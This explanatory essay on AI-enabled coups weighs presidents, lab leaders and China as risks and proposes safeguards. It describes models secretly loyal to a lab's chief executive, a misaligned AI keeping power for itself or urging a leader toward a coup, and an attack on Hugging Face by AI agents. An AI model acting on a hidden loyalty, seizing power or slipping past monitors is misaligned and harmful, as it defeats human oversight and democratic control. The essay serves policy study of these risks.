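China's rulers don't have to defeat independent courts or win contested elections. In Davidson's view, they and Russia's leaders have already completed at least half the steps in an executive coup, and could use their existing power to put loyal AI throughout society. He admitted that preventing this sometimes felt hopeless. American companies could refuse to sell their models to autocracies, but he thought that would only delay the problem, since China would eventually develop and sell its own.

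China's rulers could also threaten people elsewhere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if China and the United States had equally good AI, China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and might then take a commanding lead. If he is right, China could do worldwide harm without having better AI than the United States. But it would still need AI nearly as good, and it has far less AI compute.

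China's leaders are therefore the most likely to use AI to make their power permanent. The case that the US president is the greater risk depends on Americans having more democracy to lose, and on the much greater reach of whoever controls the leading AI industry. Americans can also do far more to restrain their own government than China's, which is a good reason for them to focus on their own first, even if it isn't the most likely to abuse AI.

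### When a president and a lab leader cooperate

A president and a lab leader could help each other, a possibility that all these comparisons leave out because they treat the candidates as rivals. The president could offer legal authority, access to the military, and protection from investigators, and the lab leader could offer the newest models and engineers who know how to alter them. The president then wouldn't have to force the company to cooperate, and the company wouldn't have to hide the system's loyalty from the people buying it.

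In the invented table, a president and a lab leader acting separately have a combined 6 per cent chance of success, ignoring the small chance that both succeed. If there were also a 5 per cent chance that they would make a joint attempt, and a 60 per cent chance that it would work, the total would rise by half:

4% + 2% + (5% × 60%) = 9%

A joint attempt has weaknesses too. More people would know about the plan, and the two leaders would have to trust each other when either might use the AI to get rid of the other. The AI Futures Project notes that a larger group has more ways to subvert a company and fewer outsiders to expose it, but that powerful AI could make human allies unnecessary.

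A president might also help a lab take power without realising it. In Kastner's scenario, a president uses the Defense Production Act to give rival labs' compute to a single company, believing this will keep the country ahead of China. The company's models are already secretly loyal to its chief executive. A later president with close ties to the chief executive makes him an adviser, and he ends up running the country from behind the scenes. This is best described as the lab seizing power by using the executive branch.

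The government and AI companies can grow closer without a conspiracy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) expects that the government may become more intertwined with AI companies, and reports that Chinese military researchers already saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as part of American state power. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Forethought's Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group of AI leaders or officials could gain control gradually, as inequality grew and people became less able to tell what was true. The 2026 accord and the Pentagon's contracts are ordinary dealings between a state and its suppliers, but they give both sides more to offer each other.

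### The cost of weakening the executive

The strongest objection to treating the executive as the foremost risk is that the executive is also the main institution able to control the other candidates. Congress can pass laws and courts can enforce them, but neither can watch for stolen model weights, answer a foreign cyberattack or shut down a data centre overnight. The AI Futures Project thinks that a suitably concerned government could prevent an AI company's chief executive from making AI loyal to himself, and that this would be much easier than preventing AI from developing its own goals. If the president had too little power to inspect labs, their leaders would be less constrained.

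The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that the need for a capable executive is real. Someone has to defend important infrastructure against smaller groups as well as large labs. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos will reach other labs and eventually open models, so that smaller groups could disrupt this infrastructure at a critical moment.

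Davidson puts the risk that AI itself will take over at about 10 per cent, much the same as his figure for a coup. If the two outcomes were equally bad, a reform that halved the risk of a coup but raised the risk of an AI takeover by more than five percentage points would do more harm than good. This is a good argument against stripping the executive of its power to inspect labs or delay a dangerous release.

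The risk of an AI takeover is a poor argument for letting a president command AI without supervision, because that could also make a takeover more likely. A commenter on Forethought's report argues that someone staging a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to supervise it, since most people would oppose the coup. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could then keep power for itself. Davidson adds that such a system might encourage an ambitious leader to attempt a coup.

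### One government project or several companies

A congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which would bring frontier development under government control. A single project could combine the country's compute, protect model weights more tightly, and pause to investigate a dangerous model without another American lab overtaking it. Davidson told Filan that the existing controls on labs and the executive were so poor that a carefully designed project might even reduce the risk of a coup.

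But a single project would have no domestic rival whose models could expose a hidden loyalty or help others resist. Forethought warns that centralisation could give the project a lead of many years, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises the possibility of "snap coups" by whoever controls superintelligent AI. A president could give orders to one agency instead of having to press several companies that could sue him or refuse to sell. Since *Slaughter*, he could probably also fire the agency's head, so Congress would find it hard to design a project that was safe from him.

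Davidson therefore prefers several private projects under strict regulation. Forethought also advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. It could be necessary if no lab knew how to control its newest models and competition kept them all from stopping. Even then, Congress could try requiring every lab to pause before merging them, because a merger would be much harder to reverse than a pause.

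### Safeguards that limit both

A rule aimed only at presidents could leave lab leaders stronger, and a rule aimed only at labs could give presidents more control over the labs. One way to avoid both problems is to separate the power to set limits from the power to give orders, a distinction Davidson draws in the Cognitive Revolution interview. A government could require every model to refuse to help with a coup without making any model loyal to the head of state. Congress could write that requirement into law, let the executive inspect the labs, and have the results sent to both parties' leaders in Congress.

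Using more than one supplier would also restrain both lab leaders and the president. Davidson suggests that one lab's model could control a military robot while another's could shut it down, and that labs could use their models to check each other's for secret loyalties. A dishonest lab leader would have to fool his competitors, and a president would have to win over two companies. This would offer less protection if every supplier depended on the president for contracts and approvals, as the leading labs increasingly do.

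Nobody, including a lab's chief executive and the president, should have private use of a powerful model without refusals or monitoring. Forethought recommends security that even a company's own senior executives can't get around. Inspectors could also monitor how labs and agencies use large amounts of compute, which might reveal an AI system running without permission or officials secretly planning a coup. If those inspectors reported only to the president, however, he would learn what the labs were doing while his own activities stayed hidden from everyone else.

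Davidson also suggests sharing strategic AI capabilities with the political parties and other parts of government. This would make exclusive access less useful, but it would be unwise for hacking or weapons design, where more copies mean more chances of theft or misuse. For those capabilities, letting cleared congressional staff see the records would be safer than giving them the model.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, as Forethought acknowledges. Davidson answers that most leaders don't start out planning a coup, so they have little reason to fight rules that don't interfere with their daily work. If labs and agencies adopt the rules before AI is capable enough to help anyone seize power, a leader who is tempted later would have to explain to his colleagues why he suddenly needed an exception.
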